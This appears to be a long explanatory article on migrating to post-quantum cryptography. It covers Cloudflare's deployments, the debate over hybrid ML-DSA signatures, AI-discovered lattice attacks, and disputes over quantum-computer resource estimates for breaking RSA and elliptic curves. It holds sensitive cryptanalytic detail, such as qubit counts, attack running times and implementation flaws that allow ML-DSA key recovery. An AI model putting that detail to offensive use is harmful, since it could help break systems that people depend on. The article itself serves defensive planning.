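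Replacing keys often therefore defends against a slow quantum computer, but only if every key higher in the chain is also safe.

Short-lived keys offer little protection against a fast machine like Google's, and its owner might prefer to read recorded traffic anyway. Cloudflare's more urgent task would then be to extend post-quantum encryption to the 27 per cent of human connections that still lack it, and to older links to customers' servers. Either type of machine could come first, so it makes sense to finish the encryption work while replacing the long-lived signing keys.

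Cloudflare's milestones don't follow this order exactly. It upgraded connections to customers' servers first because it could do so without the browser makers. The root keys of public certificate authorities are much better targets for attackers, but replacing them requires many organisations to coordinate.

### Signatures nearly forty times as large

The main technical obstacle is sending the new signatures and keys, which are much larger. An elliptic-curve signature on P-256 takes 64 bytes, while one from ML-DSA-44, the smallest standard version of ML-DSA, takes 2,420, almost 38 times as many. The public key grows from 64 bytes to 1,312. Westerbaan says ML-DSA's lattice calculations are typically faster than those for elliptic curves.

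The old signatures were so small that engineers used them freely. When a browser connects to a website, the server typically sends its own signature and five others that authenticate the certificate and the authorities behind it. At 64 bytes each, the six old signatures total 384 bytes, which hardly matters. Six ML-DSA-44 signatures total 14,520 bytes, not counting the larger public keys.

Someone streaming a video wouldn't notice another 15 kilobytes, but about half of the connections Cloudflare sees over QUIC, a newer protocol used mostly by browsers, carry less than 8 kilobytes in total. An 8-kilobyte connection would grow to about 22 kilobytes, and signatures would make up roughly two thirds of it. Westerbaan put the share at three quarters, which would be right for a connection that started at about 5 kilobytes.

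The extra delay comes in jumps. A server sends a limited batch of data and then waits for the browser to confirm that it has arrived. If the certificates don't fit into the first batch, the browser has to wait for another round trip. Cao (2026), in *Network Impact of Post-Quantum Certificate Chain sizes on Time to First Byte*, found such jumps as certificates passed the limit. The added delay depends on distance, since a round trip across an ocean takes much longer than one to a server in the same city.

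Some connections might fail altogether, as some did when browsers adopted post-quantum key agreement. The browser's contribution to the exchange grew from 32 bytes to about a kilobyte, so the opening message took two packets instead of one. The rules had always allowed two-packet messages, but some firewalls and other network equipment had never received one and couldn't handle it. Westerbaan says the change failed in 1 per cent of cases.

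Those failures were surprisingly hard to find. When Chrome turned on the new method for a tenth of its users, everything looked fine. When it did so for all users, reports arrived from organisations where the connection had presumably already been failing for some employees. Nobody had reported the problem to Google or Cloudflare while it affected only a few people. Westerbaan concludes that engineers can't predict such faults and have to make the change to find them.

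Larger certificates may break more connections. Swapping in ML-DSA directly would push the opening exchange past 10 kilobytes and break roughly 5 per cent of connections, according to Tech Times' *Post-Quantum TLS Certificates* (2026). A browser maker could hardly turn on such a change by default, even if the true figure is lower.

### How Merkle Tree Certificates save space

A certificate authority currently signs each certificate separately. With Merkle Tree Certificates, it collects many certificates in a public log and signs them as a batch. It first computes a hash of each certificate, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the certificate. It then combines the fingerprints in pairs, hashes each pair, and repeats until only one fingerprint remains. A signature on that fingerprint covers the whole batch.

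To show that its certificate belongs to the batch, a website sends the browser the neighbouring fingerprints needed to recalculate the path from that certificate to the top. For a million certificates, that takes about 20 fingerprints. At 32 bytes each, they add up to 640 bytes, about a quarter of the size of one ML-DSA-44 signature. Doubling the number of certificates adds 32 bytes. Shor's algorithm doesn't break hashes, so the proof also withstands a quantum computer.

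Most of the saving comes from sending the big signatures less often. The browser can fetch the signed top fingerprints separately and reuse them for many websites. During a visit, the server sends its proof, its public key and one live signature to show that it holds the private key. With ML-DSA-44 these total about 4.4 kilobytes, compared with 15 kilobytes for the six signatures alone. Tech Times describes the result as smaller than today's exchange, which looks optimistic for a website that already uses compact elliptic-curve certificates.

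A browser without the latest top fingerprints needs a standalone version of the certificate, which still carries the large signatures, so the benefit depends on browsers keeping up to date. In Cao's comparison, certificate chains could be two to three times as large before the extra delay set in with Merkle Tree Certificates, but only about 1.6 times as large with the other size reductions available to content networks.

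The design also improves security. Today an authority issues a certificate and logs it as a separate step. In the new system a certificate works only if it is in the log, so a forger would have to either leave a public trace or forge the log's signatures as well.

Cloudflare has tested these certificates with Chrome and is setting up its own certificate authority to issue them for free from early 2027. Zorz (2026) reports in *Post-quantum website certificates from Cloudflare are scheduled for early 2027* that it has applied to four root programmes, through which browser and operating system makers decide which authorities to trust. It still needs Chrome's approval, so browsers might not accept its certificates even if it is ready to issue them in March. But support for the format is growing. Ivezic (2026) reports in *Apple MTC Policy Raises the Bar for Post-Quantum PKI* that Let's Encrypt,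 a large free certificate authority, chose it in June and that Apple's root programme committed to it in September.

### Corporate tunnels and domain names

Two other releases in 2026 show that progress outside the browser is uneven. On 30 April, Cloudflare (2026) made post-quantum encryption generally available for IPsec, a protocol companies use to build encrypted tunnels between offices and data centres. The tunnels use a hybrid scheme that includes ML-KEM and work with recent Cisco and Fortinet equipment.

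The full specification for post-quantum IPsec appeared only in late 2025, about four years after its counterpart for the web. Cloudflare blames part of the delay on the IPsec community's interest in quantum key distribution, which needs special hardware and a dedicated physical link between the two sides. Some manufacturers chose their own combinations of algorithms before the specification was ready. Palo Alto Networks released a product early, and as of April its equipment could not make post-quantum connections with Cloudflare's.

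The April release only protects traffic from later decryption. IPsec still lacked a standard for post-quantum authentication, which may be the hardest part of the 2027 deadline to meet. If the standard comes late, Cloudflare will have to leave part of its corporate service unfinished or adopt its own method, with the same risk of incompatibility.

The other release concerns DNSSEC, which adds signatures to the system that turns a website's name into a numerical address. Without it, someone can forge the answer to a lookup and send a visitor to the wrong machine. In September, Cloudflare's lookup service 1.1.1.1 began checking ML-DSA-44 signatures. In *1.1.1.1 now supports post-quantum DNSSEC*, Neuteboom and Westerbaan explain that many systems limit these answers to 1,232 bytes so that each fits in one packet. A single ML-DSA-44 signature is nearly twice that size, so the server sends a shortened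 answer and 1.1.1.1 repeats the lookup over a connection that allows larger ones.

DNSSEC has a downgrade problem too, because domains will need to publish old signatures beside new ones for years, and a lookup service may normally accept either. Cloudflare set its own lookup service, 1.1.1.1, to reject any answer without a valid ML-DSA signature if the level above the domain has signed a record showing that the domain uses ML-DSA. Older services can still use the old signatures.

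This works only if the records from every level above, up to the root, are also safe from forgery. An attacker who broke the root's key could forge answers for any domain. Cloudflare plans to add ML-DSA signing for the domains it hosts and to support the matching records in its registration service. The operators of the root and of the registries for endings such as .com would have to do the rest.

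## Filippo Valsorda's argument for replacing signatures now

Most programmers use whatever cryptography comes with their programming language. Filippo Valsorda helps maintain it for Go, a language common in server software. He used to hold the usual view that post-quantum key exchange, in which two computers agree on a secret, was urgent but signatures could wait. In early April 2026, about a week after the two papers came out, Valsorda (2026) wrote in *A Cryptography Engineer's Perspective on Quantum Computing Timelines* that he had changed his mind. He had spent months on a draft advising engineers to take their time over signatures, and he now considered it wrong. He argued that if engineers have to finish the move to post-quantum cryptography by 2029 instead of 2035, they must deploy the post-quantum signatures that already exist.

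### Relying on other people's expertise

Valsorda admits that he doesn't know what all the physics in the two papers means. He sees his job as assessing risk for the people who use his software, and he relies on specialists for the physics. He cites Heather Adkins and Sophie Schmieg of Google, who gave 2029 as their deadline, and the theorist Scott Aaronson, who compared the present to 1939 and 1940, when physicists stopped publishing research on nuclear fission. He also mentions a workshop on post-quantum cryptography a few weeks earlier, where the predicted timelines were much shorter than they had been two years before.

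These people are credible, but their warnings are less independent than they seem. Adkins and Schmieg work on security for a company that builds quantum computers. They may know things that outsiders don't, but their employer also benefits from seeming close to success, and setting a deadline for upgrading is different from forecasting when a machine will exist. Aaronson is a theorist who says he trusts hardware specialists' judgement of the date over his own. Much of the evidence therefore comes from a fairly small group of people who build the machines.

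A Global Risk Institute survey of experts also supports this view, though over a longer period. Their averaged odds of a code-breaking machine within ten years were between 28 and 49 per cent, according to *AI and encryption* (Membrey, 2026). TIME's figure of 39 per cent, about the midpoint of that range, probably comes from the same survey. Membrey works for ExpressVPN, which sells post-quantum encryption, but the odds come from the survey.

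Peter Gutmann, a computer scientist at the University of Auckland, disputes that the industry needs to rush into post-quantum cryptography. He argued this in a talk titled "Why Quantum Cryptanalysis is Bollocks", which APNIC's *A load of old…* (2025) describes. He also co-wrote a paper that mocked quantum factoring records by matching them with an abacus and a dog. Valsorda replies that such papers are funny but show a lack of expertise. He quotes Aaronson, who says that asking when someone will factor 35 is like asking the Manhattan Project in 1943 for a small nuclear explosion. A quantum computer needs working error correction before it can factor any number of interesting size, and after that the step to large numbers is much shorter.

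The cryptographer Daniel J. Bernstein had already made a similar reply, writing that Gutmann's logic, applied 70 years earlier, would have ruled out landing on the Moon (Bernstein 2025). Both analogies show why the lack of small results is weak evidence against a large machine, but they assume that the engineering will work, so they give no reason to expect such a machine by 2030.

Valsorda also makes the slower machine sound slightly more capable than it would be. He mentions Oratomic's 10,000 qubits and adds that breaking even one key a month could be catastrophic, but a machine of that size would take years to break each key.

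### How sure anyone can be about 2030

Valsorda's argument centers on whether anyone can rule out a cryptographically relevant quantum computer (CRQC) by 2030, rather than the usual question of whether one is likely by then. He asks, "are you 100% sure a CRQC will NOT exist in 2030?" In his view, anyone who thinks the danger "could be bad, or it could be nothing" has already answered no. Users want much better than even odds of being secure, so a machine that will probably never exist could still justify replacing signatures now.

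Taken literally, the test is too strict, since nobody is 100 per cent sure of anything of this kind. In the same passage, Valsorda gives a more usable version, that no non-expert can conclude from what the experts say that the chance is below 1 per cent. That seems right. Westerbaan, who is worried, put the chance for 2029 at "maybe 1%". If only a tenth of the probability in the survey's lower figure fell before the end of 2030, the chance would be 2.8 per cent.

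In a discussion of the post that fkooman started, one self-described non-expert spent an evening on the subject and could not see how a code-breaking quantum computer would arrive by 2030. Engineers would have to solve several problems at once, and any of them might take years. These are reasonable grounds for thinking that such a machine is unlikely by then, but Valsorda already allows for that in his argument.

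Valsorda considers even a 1 per cent risk too high, because cryptographers are used to far smaller ones. He recalls a reviewer, whom he agreed with, objecting to a design that gave an attacker a 1 in 536,870,912 chance of success after an enormous amount of work, because the usual target is about 1 in 4 billion. But the comparison makes his case look stronger than it is. A designer can calculate those odds and easily improve them, often by making a number a few bits longer. The chance of a quantum computer by 2030 is a matter of judgement, and reducing the harm means changing a large part of the world's software.

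A better reason to agree with Valsorda is that replacing signatures too late would do much more harm than replacing them too early, so even a small chance that he is right about the date justifies starting now. Organisations will have to replace these signatures anyway. Membrey notes that NIST, the US standards body, wants the vulnerable algorithms phased out after 2030 and disallowed after 2035. If Valsorda is wrong, engineers will have done necessary work a few years early and put large signatures into protocols that they could have redesigned more neatly. But attackers will be able to forge logins and software updates if he is right and organisations wait.

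The same reasoning causes trouble for him later, however. Nobody can be 100 per cent sure that ML-DSA will hold either.

### What he would replace and what he would leave alone

Valsorda recommends putting ML-DSA signatures into formats designed for much smaller ones, except on the web, where Merkle Tree Certificates are nearly ready. He doesn't like the result, but he no longer thinks engineers have time to wait for a smaller post-quantum signature or for protocols that use fewer signatures.

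Valsorda wants software to treat any key exchange without post-quantum protection as a possible compromise and to warn the user, as the remote-login program OpenSSH already does. He argues that it is very hard to be certain that nothing in recorded traffic will still matter in three years. The advice suits administrators, who can act on a warning. It would work less well in a browser, where warnings would appear so often that people would probably learn to ignore them.

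Encrypted files have the same problem. Valsorda maintains a file encryption tool called age, which had gained support for post-quantum keys only a few months earlier. He expects age to start warning about the older keys soon and eventually to refuse them.

He also thinks engineers should stop deploying new schemes that a quantum computer could break, even if that means losing some useful tools that have no good replacement. For instance, older cryptography lets two people who know each other's public keys each work out a shared secret without exchanging any messages. The post-quantum standards have no equivalent, because ML-KEM requires one side to send something to the other first.

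Like Westerbaan, Valsorda would leave 128-bit symmetric keys alone. Grover's algorithm needs only about 2^64 steps to find one, but those steps have to run one after another, and sharing the search among many machines helps very little. Valsorda assumes the attacker can run 2^64 operations in sequence, about as many as an ordinary computer performs in a decade. The quantum circuit would then need about 2^106 operations in total, or more than 4 trillion at every step for ten years. APNIC's *Don't throw the (cryptographic) baby out with the bathwater* (2026) quotes his later statement about the standard cipher with keys of this length: "AES-128 is safe against quantum computers." He objects to rules that demand 256-bit keys as part of the post-quantum upgrade because they give engineers extra work and make it harder to get different products to use a common set of algorithms.

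Valsorda is most pessimistic about hardware attestation. Some processors, including those with Intel's SGX or AMD's SEV-SNP, can run a program in a sealed area and sign a statement identifying it, so a customer can trust a computer in someone else's data centre. The signing keys and the manufacturers' root keys are not post-quantum, and he had heard of no progress in replacing them. New chips take years to design and sell. He had to reassess one project because of this, and he now regards attestation as barely an extra layer of defence.

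The change also affects Valsorda's own work. Half of the cryptography packages in Go's standard library would suddenly become insecure, and the maintainers will have to decide how long to keep them for compatibility. He had just begun teaching a doctoral course at the University of Bologna and planned to present RSA and elliptic curves only as legacy algorithms. He was much less impressed by Google's secrecy about its circuits, calling the paper "a bit goofy".

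### One signature or two

Valsorda's most disputed advice is to use ML-DSA alone rather than as half of a hybrid signature. A hybrid protects against an unexpected failure of ML-DSA only in some circumstances.

| What goes wrong | ML-DSA alone | Elliptic curve and ML-DSA together |
|---|---|---|
| An ordinary computer can break ML-DSA, and no quantum computer exists yet | broken | secure |
| An ordinary computer can break ML-DSA, and quantum computers exist but are scarce | broken | an attacker needs time on a quantum computer for each key |
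| Only a quantum computer can break ML-DSA | broken once a suitable machine exists | broken once a suitable machine exists |
| A quantum computer can break elliptic curves but not ML-DSA | secure | secure |

Valsorda thinks hybrid signatures, which combine a conventional algorithm with a post-quantum one, offer too little benefit for the time they take. He accepts hybrids for key exchange, where the two sides create temporary keys, mix the two resulting secrets and discard the keys. Signing keys, by contrast, last for years. Programs have to store them, certificates have to describe them, and users may have to choose between types. The draft standard for composite signatures, which package the two algorithms as one, defines 18 types of key. In mid-April, Valsorda told the working group for TLS, the protocol that secures web connections, that composites would hurt the ecosystem.

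Valsorda's best evidence about delay comes from his own tool, age. He held back post-quantum keys because he wanted to use a hybrid for key exchange, which depended on a standards group that took almost two years to settle on a label for it without changing the design. He considers hybrids for key exchange the easy kind.

Symbolic Software (2026), a cryptography consultancy, reached nearly the same position on 13 April, calling hybrids compelling for key exchange and far less necessary for signatures. The distinction makes sense because a failure of ML-KEM in 2035 would expose everything an eavesdropper had recorded since 2026, unless a second algorithm also protected it. If ML-DSA failed that year, people could stop accepting it, and no login from 2026 would be at risk. However, the owner of a satellite or a car may not be able to replace the algorithm at all.

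Bernstein, who designed the widely used elliptic-curve signature Ed25519 with colleagues, wants ML-DSA used together with Ed25519. His main worry is faulty software. In June he published a paper demonstrating attacks that exploit two kinds of mistake programmers might make when implementing ML-DSA, according to *Bernstein Demonstrates ML-DSA Key Recovery in Under One Second* (2026). In each case, a laptop recovered a working equivalent of the private key within a second. He estimates that 25 per cent of ML-DSA libraries will have severe flaws when first released, and concludes that using ML-DSA without Ed25519 damages security.

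The demonstrations show that a mistake could be disastrous, but they are little evidence of how often programmers will make one. The 25 per cent figure is a projection and counts libraries rather than users, and most users depend on a few well-tested libraries. Valsorda (2026), who writes this kind of software, says that ML-KEM and ML-DSA are easier to implement than the older algorithms, and he expects very few bugs. A participant in figsoda's discussion, *A bet on whether ML-KEM-768 or X25519 will break first*, knew of only one vulnerability in released ML-KEM or ML-DSA libraries. Few products used ML-DSA, though, so people had had less opportunity to find flaws in it.

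Combining two algorithms can also go wrong. Marc Penninga, who favours ML-DSA alone, put this as a formula on the TLS mailing list. If the elliptic-curve half fails with probability p and the ML-DSA half with probability q, and the failures are independent, both halves fail with probability pq. Penninga (2026) adds r, the probability of an accident in joining them, so the hybrid fails with probability pq + r. ML-DSA alone fails with probability q, so the hybrid is safer only if r is less than q(1 − p). If p is 1 per cent and q is 5 per cent, for example, r must be below 4.95 per cent. Once a quantum computer can break elliptic curves at will, p is 1 and the hybrid can only add risk.

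The formula clarifies where the two sides disagree. If q is near Bernstein's 25 per cent, the hybrid is worthwhile unless accidents in joining the algorithms are extremely common. If q is as small as Valsorda thinks, even rare accidents would cancel the benefit. Nobody has good measurements of q or r.

Penninga also gives an example of what r might include. ML-DSA prevents an attacker from making a second valid signature even for a message that the owner has already signed. The composite designs guarantee only that an attacker can't sign a new message. That is enough for most purposes, but every protocol designer would have to check. *Hybrid Signature Spectrums* (Bindel, Hale and colleagues, 2026) lists further properties that a designer may want, such as making it impossible to separate one of the two signatures and use it on its own.

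Supporters of composites have reasonable answers. One in figsoda's discussion argued that the code joining the two signatures is far simpler than either algorithm and hides the choice from the application. A reader in fkooman's discussion suggested allowing only one elliptic-curve algorithm, which would remove most of the 18 key types. Valsorda makes an exception for protocols that can already carry several signatures, because they can require one of each kind. For other protocols, his objection about time looks stronger than the one about safety, because maintaining a second algorithm and the code that joins the two leaves less time to make ML-DSA safe.

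Everyone in this dispute is also relying on uncertain judgments about mathematics. Valsorda again defers to experts, including Schmieg, whose deadline for quantum computers he cites. He adds that the NSA has approved ML-KEM and ML-DSA for top-secret material, and that lattice cryptography is older now than elliptic-curve cryptography was when it was first deployed. Symbolic Software points out that an early lattice scheme dates from 1997.

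Matthew Green, another well-known cryptographer, is less confident, and the two have made a public bet. According to daily.dev, Green is betting that mathematicians will break ML-KEM-768, a common version of ML-KEM, before anyone breaks the elliptic-curve method X25519 with a quantum computer. Valsorda is betting the reverse. The loser gives $5,000 to charity, and if neither breaks by the end of 2040, nobody pays. They also have a smaller wager on whether ML-KEM-768's security will fall below the 128-bit standard. Green is not betting that quantum computers will never arrive, and Valsorda could still win in 2039 even if he is wrong about 2030.

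### What Claude found about lattices

The first bad news for lattice-based cryptography came in July 2026, when Anthropic's AI model Claude Mythos found a better attack on HAWK, a proposed post-quantum signature scheme. According to Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses*, the attack halves HAWK's effective key size. HAWK had reached the third round of a NIST competition but was not a standard. Green explained in *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) that the attack does not work even against Falcon, a related scheme, because Falcon relies on a different problem.

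The second result concerned the standards. On 30 November Anthropic published four papers on lattices, based on work by unreleased Claude models. Faisal (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Claude Found a Theoretical Crack in Post-Quantum Encryption* that a computer had checked the proofs of 132 main theorems. Anthropic had shared drafts two weeks earlier with the US government and independent cryptographers. Some of those cryptographers belong to the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a new panel of 21 specialists that published an assessment the same day as the papers.

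The main result is a quantum algorithm for problems on module lattices, the structured lattices used in ML-KEM and ML-DSA. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) describes the algorithm's running time as quasi-polynomial, which means it grows much more slowly with the size of the lattice than the exponential rate cryptographers had expected. Using a larger lattice would therefore add less security than they thought.

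The algorithm is useless to an attacker at the sizes people use. CIRG found that it needs vastly more computation than the best earlier attacks, which are themselves far out of reach. Breaking even the smallest versions of ML-KEM and ML-DSA would take far more than 2 to the power 1,000 quantum operations, a number with 302 digits. Otto (2026), in *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention*, gives that number as a lower bound. By comparison, the number of Toffoli gates in Google's circuit for breaking an elliptic-curve key has eight digits.

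Ryan (2026), a cryptographer at the security firm Trail of Bits, notes in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* that Anthropic also describes the attack as impractical against both standards. Ryan advised people who already use the standards to do nothing for now, because a rushed change could introduce a worse mistake. Anthropic reported no better attack by ordinary computers on any mainstream lattice scheme, and no better quantum attack on unstructured lattices. Its other papers strengthened the case for unstructured lattices, which are slower to use.

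The threat is to long-term confidence. CIRG expects someone to improve the algorithm soon, and nobody knows whether the improvements will extend to the real standards. The long record of study that Valsorda and Symbolic Software cite also counts for a little less when an AI model can find something human specialists missed.

Many people took the news as support for hybrids, including Membrey, who advised businesses to switch now but not to trust the new encryption alone. However, the news mostly doesn't support the usual hybrid, which uses an elliptic curve as its second algorithm. Claude's attack needs a quantum computer far larger than the one that would break the elliptic curve, so anyone able to carry it out could break both halves. The usual hybrid protects against attacks by ordinary computers, and Anthropic found no improvement in those. CIRG does mention in a footnote separate attacks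 on structured lattices by ordinary computers, which are slightly faster in theory and build on a recent OpenAI result. If those attacks improved, Bernstein's case would be much stronger.

The finding better supports pairing two post-quantum algorithms that rely on different mathematics. CIRG encourages such hybrids and wants NIST to standardise more alternatives, even if they are less efficient. NIST has already chosen HQC, which is not based on lattices, as a backup for key exchange. The hash-based standard SLH-DSA is an option for signatures, but its smallest signature is 7,856 bytes, more than three times the size of an ML-DSA-44 signature. That would be a problem for engineers who are struggling to fit ML-DSA into their protocols.

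CIRG's advice also conflicts with Valsorda's on security levels. He chose ML-DSA-44, the smallest version, because it has some margin against minor advances, while CIRG recommends the highest security level that each application can support. CIRG also advises continuing the move to post-quantum cryptography, because a quantum computer could break the existing systems with far fewer resources. On this point, the finding doesn't undermine Valsorda's main argument.

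His advice had changed practice only a little by 1 December, when Ryan wrote that ML-KEM was in most browsers and web servers but ML-DSA was still uncommon in protocols. Ryan added that some organisations had begun to sign software and certificates with ML-DSA.

Four days later, Anthropic (2026) said in a joint statement with OpenAI that each company, working on its own, had discovered mathematical flaws in some of the cryptography now in use online. These flaws are unrelated to the lattice papers and do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards. The companies did not name the algorithms and said there was no immediate threat to the public, but they brought the migration of their own systems forward to the first half of 2027. If elliptic curves are affected, an elliptic-curve signature used alongside ML-DSA is a weaker backup than Bernstein assumed in June, and the case for replacing the old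 signatures no longer depends only on when a quantum computer arrives.

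## Doubts about the estimates, and the replies

How soon the old signatures need replacing depends partly on how hard it would be to build the machines in the two papers. Several physicists thought the papers, or the coverage of them, made building the machines look easier than it is. They mostly accepted the calculations but questioned the assumptions about the hardware. Many of these physicists, like most of the papers' authors, work for companies that build quantum computers, so few people in the dispute are neutral.

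### Assuming better qubits

Jeff Thompson, an associate professor at Princeton, told Ostrovsky that many of the Oratomic team's assumptions were "untested". He added that it is "very easy" to make the computer smaller "if you just assume better qubits". Thompson is also chief executive of Logiqal, a start-up that competes with Oratomic in atomic quantum computing. This gives him a reason to play down the paper, although he also benefits if investors have confidence in the technology.

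Thompson is right that the size of the machine is sensitive to the quality of its qubits, because more reliable qubits need less error correction. For the memory in Oratomic's middle-sized design, the team extrapolates that the failure rate scales with the tenth power of the atoms' error rate, so halving the atoms' errors would make the memory fail about 1,000 times less often. The design allows about seven errors in 10,000 operations, and with twice that many the calculation would almost certainly fail.

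Oratomic's lower estimate comes mostly from packing logical qubits tightly, which depends on the atoms' ability to move. Better qubits account for little of the reduction. The paper from Oratomic and Caltech also describes a version with a larger memory, which needs 11 per cent more atoms (13,255 instead of 11,961) but tolerates a third more errors, about nine in 10,000 operations. The error rates are also plausible, since the best existing machines, with up to a few hundred qubits, make roughly one error in 1,000 operations.

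Thompson's objection applies better to speed. The Oratomic team assumes that each round of error checking takes one millisecond, but a recent experiment on a smaller system took several. Running times grow in proportion, so if a round took three milliseconds, the middle-sized machine would need more than two years to break a P-256 key instead of 264 days, and the smallest would need more than seven years. The team replies that the experimenters hadn't tried to be fast, and that its own codes need only simple movements of the atoms. It also suggests ways to make the machine hundreds of times faster, but admits that nobody has built those into a complete design.

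Google's estimate is less open to this criticism. Babbush and colleagues assumed existing hardware, with one error in 1,000 operations, scaled up to a size that hasn't been tested. They point out that the machine could be much smaller under bolder assumptions.

### Parts that work separately

Maria Violaris is a physicist at Oxford Quantum Circuits, which builds superconducting quantum computers. She told Physics World that Oratomic's small design depends mostly on things that leading laboratories have shown "to work individually", while its fast design relies on "more speculative assumptions that need future innovation".

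The paper supports her on both points. For the small designs, physicists had trapped 6,100 atoms, run error-corrected calculations on up to 500, and replaced lost atoms during operation, but in separate experiments. Accurate operations between pairs of atoms had worked only in regions of a few hundred atoms, because they need intense laser light. The paper proposes sweeping the laser across the array. Each operation now lasts about 200 billionths of a second, and the laser then sits idle for at least 1,000 times as long, so one beam could in principle serve far more atoms. The paper says these abilities "appear to be mutually compatible", which is reasonable but has not been demonstrated.

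The estimate of ten days to break a P-256 key comes from the fast design, which is the more speculative of the two. That design needs up to 130 Toffoli gates to run at once. In earlier work, researchers simulated about ten parallel logical measurements on related codes and found that they caused few extra errors. The Oratomic team assumes that this will still hold with many more. A later paper on denser codes strengthened another part of the fast design, but going from ten parallel measurements to more than a hundred is still a projection.

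Other critics thought the accounting was unclear. Some wrote on SciRate, a website where physicists discuss new preprints. A reader commenting on Aaronson's 1 April blog post, *Quantum computing bombshells that are not April Fools*, said people on SciRate had estimated that the smallest machine would take about 117 years to break RSA-2048. The reader complained that the headline figure of 10,000 qubits hid this.

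The body of the paper answers much of the complaint. It charts the running times of every design and explains how the team counted the atoms. The total includes the atoms that hold data, but only half of those needed to run both kinds of error check at once. This is because the design runs them one after the other. The summary at the top is less helpful, because it gives the size of the smallest machine without its running time.

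One uncertainty in the accounting is harder to remove because Google withheld its circuits. The Oratomic team had to estimate the average time per gate from two standard subroutines, one for adding and one for looking up values in a table, which it expected to account for most of the gates. If the gates in Google's circuits are distributed differently, the atomic running times for elliptic curves will change, and they could get longer or shorter.

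### Still stuck at 21

A more popular objection is that quantum computers can hardly factor anything. The same comment under Aaronson's post says that none had reliably factored a number larger than 21 with Shor's algorithm, and that even factoring 21 required knowing the answer beforehand. It cites the paper by Peter Gutmann and Stephan Neuhaus, who matched the published quantum factoring records with a VIC-20 home computer from 1981, an abacus and a dog. Another reader estimated that each new number had taken about five years of worldwide work, and offered to bet $10 that no quantum computer would have factored 100 by 2426.

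Aaronson largely agrees with Gutmann that the record of quantum factoring is poor. He accepts that factoring 15 with Shor's algorithm decades ago was a stunt. People have also factored numbers of six or seven digits on quantum annealers, a different kind of machine, but he calls those results worthless because the method doesn't beat ordinary computers and doesn't scale.

Researchers disagree about what the factoring records predict. Aaronson argued, and Valsorda repeated, that small factoring results mean little before error correction works. A machine without error correction can carry out thousands of operations before errors ruin the result, while factoring an RSA-2048 key takes billions, as Pappalardo, Goudarzi and colleagues note in *Shor's algorithm compiled on cat qubits* (2026). Error correction can close a gap that slightly better qubits can't, because once the physical qubits are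 good enough, each increase in the size of the code makes logical errors many times rarer. Aaronson expects that after someone factors 15 on a fully error-corrected machine, reaching RSA-2048 should "merely" be a matter of scaling up.

A lot of engineering remains, since breaking RSA-2048 takes more than 1,000 logical qubits. In the meantime, Aaronson suggests measuring progress by how accurate two-qubit operations are, how accurate they must be for error correction to work, and how many physical qubits each logical qubit will require.

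He also challenged sceptics to name the step that will fail between today's machines and full error correction on a few thousand qubits. Some candidates were already in the comment about 21: keeping large numbers of qubits stable, errors that hit many qubits at once, and working out corrections fast enough. The second is a fair concern about the Oratomic paper, whose simulations use a standard model of random errors in individual operations. If a single disturbance could upset hundreds of atoms at once, the paper's extrapolated failure rates would be too low.

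The physicist Tim Palmer makes a more radical objection. He predicts that quantum computers will never break RSA because quantum mechanics is not quite right. Aaronson replies that no discovery in the past hundred years or more has changed physics as much as that one would. He expects experiments to refute Palmer's theory before long, and thinks it would be madness to stake the internet's security on such hopes.

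One reader asked what the smallest problem worth solving with Shor's algorithm on an error-corrected machine would be. Pappalardo and colleagues proposed an answer in October. Their benchmark, which ordinary computers can already solve, is a discrete logarithm problem with a 512-bit prime. To solve it, a quantum computer would need every component of an attack on RSA-2048, including some that toy factoring problems don't need. On their hardware, the computation would take about 6,700 qubits and 21 minutes.

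Breaking RSA-2048 on the same hardware would take about 22,600 qubits, only 3.4 times as many. If these figures are roughly right, the first factoring record to impress sceptics could come fairly soon before a machine that can break encryption in use. Anyone who waited for that record would then have little time to replace vulnerable systems.

### Aaronson's dates

Aaronson is a theorist at the University of Texas at Austin, and Ostrovsky describes him as unaffiliated with either team. He does know people on both teams. He calls Oratomic's John Preskill a friend of his blog, and he sat on a panel convened by the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase with Dan Boneh and Justin Drake, who co-wrote the Google paper. But he doesn't appear to be selling a quantum computer, and he has spent 20 years criticising exaggerated claims about them.

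His first estimate, on 1 April, was that the two papers would save "maybe a year?" out of an unknown number of years. He cited a figure of 25,000 physical qubits for breaking Bitcoin signatures, which is close to the 26,000 in Oratomic's fast design. Even this modest estimate therefore relies on the design that Violaris considers speculative.

When a reader accused Aaronson of adding to the hype, he replied that he had never called a code-breaking machine imminent, but couldn't promise that one was more than three or four years away. He thinks people should assume late dates when they hope for useful applications of quantum computing and early dates when they plan for code-breaking. This is sensible advice about risk, but it means his warnings are not forecasts of the most likely date.

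He went further on 29 April in *Will you heed my warnings NOW?* (2026), writing that some of the most reputable people in quantum hardware and error correction were telling him that a machine able to break deployed cryptography "ought to be possible by around 2029". He acknowledged that they might be too optimistic and described himself as "not a timing guy".

Aaronson's post is stronger evidence of what specialists believe than of when the machine will be built. He doesn't name the specialists or say how many there were, so readers can't check their track records or employers. Saying that a machine "ought to be possible" by 2029 is also different from predicting that one will exist by then. This may partly explain why Westerbaan could put the chance for that year at about 1 per cent and still be worried.

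Aaronson adds that the companies have no plans to slow down to give security engineers time. He says they argue that someone will build the machine anyway, and that it's better for American companies to do it openly than for foreign intelligence agencies to do it in secret. He asks whether this reasoning is suspiciously convenient and leaves readers to decide. The motive hardly matters for planning, because defenders can't count on the companies to wait.

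### A smaller machine for RSA

The estimates kept falling after March. In October, Pappalardo and colleagues, nine of whom work at the French company Alice & Bob, calculated that a machine with 22,593 qubits could break an RSA-2048 key in 3.14 days. Oratomic's fastest design needs about 102,000 atoms and 97 days.

Alice & Bob's hardware uses "cat qubits", named after Schrödinger's cat. Most error-correcting codes have to guard against two basic kinds of error: bit flips, which swap 0 and 1, and phase flips, which change the relation between them. A cat qubit stores its state in an electromagnetic field inside a superconducting circuit. Adding photons to the field makes bit flips exponentially rarer, while phase flips increase only in proportion to the number of photons. If bit flips become rare enough, the code has to correct only phase flips and needs far fewer qubits.

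The headline figure assumes no bit flips during the calculation, which would require each qubit to go about 100 years without one. Even the easier 512-bit benchmark would require about two months without a flip. Both periods are far longer than any measured so far. The paper shows how the figure changes under other assumptions.

| Version of the cat-qubit machine | Qubits | Time for one RSA-2048 key |
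|---|---|---|
| Bit flips about once a century | 22,593 | 3.14 days |
| The same, with phase flips twice as common | 25,673 | 3.63 days |
| Bit flips about once an hour | about 45,000 | at least 3.14 days |
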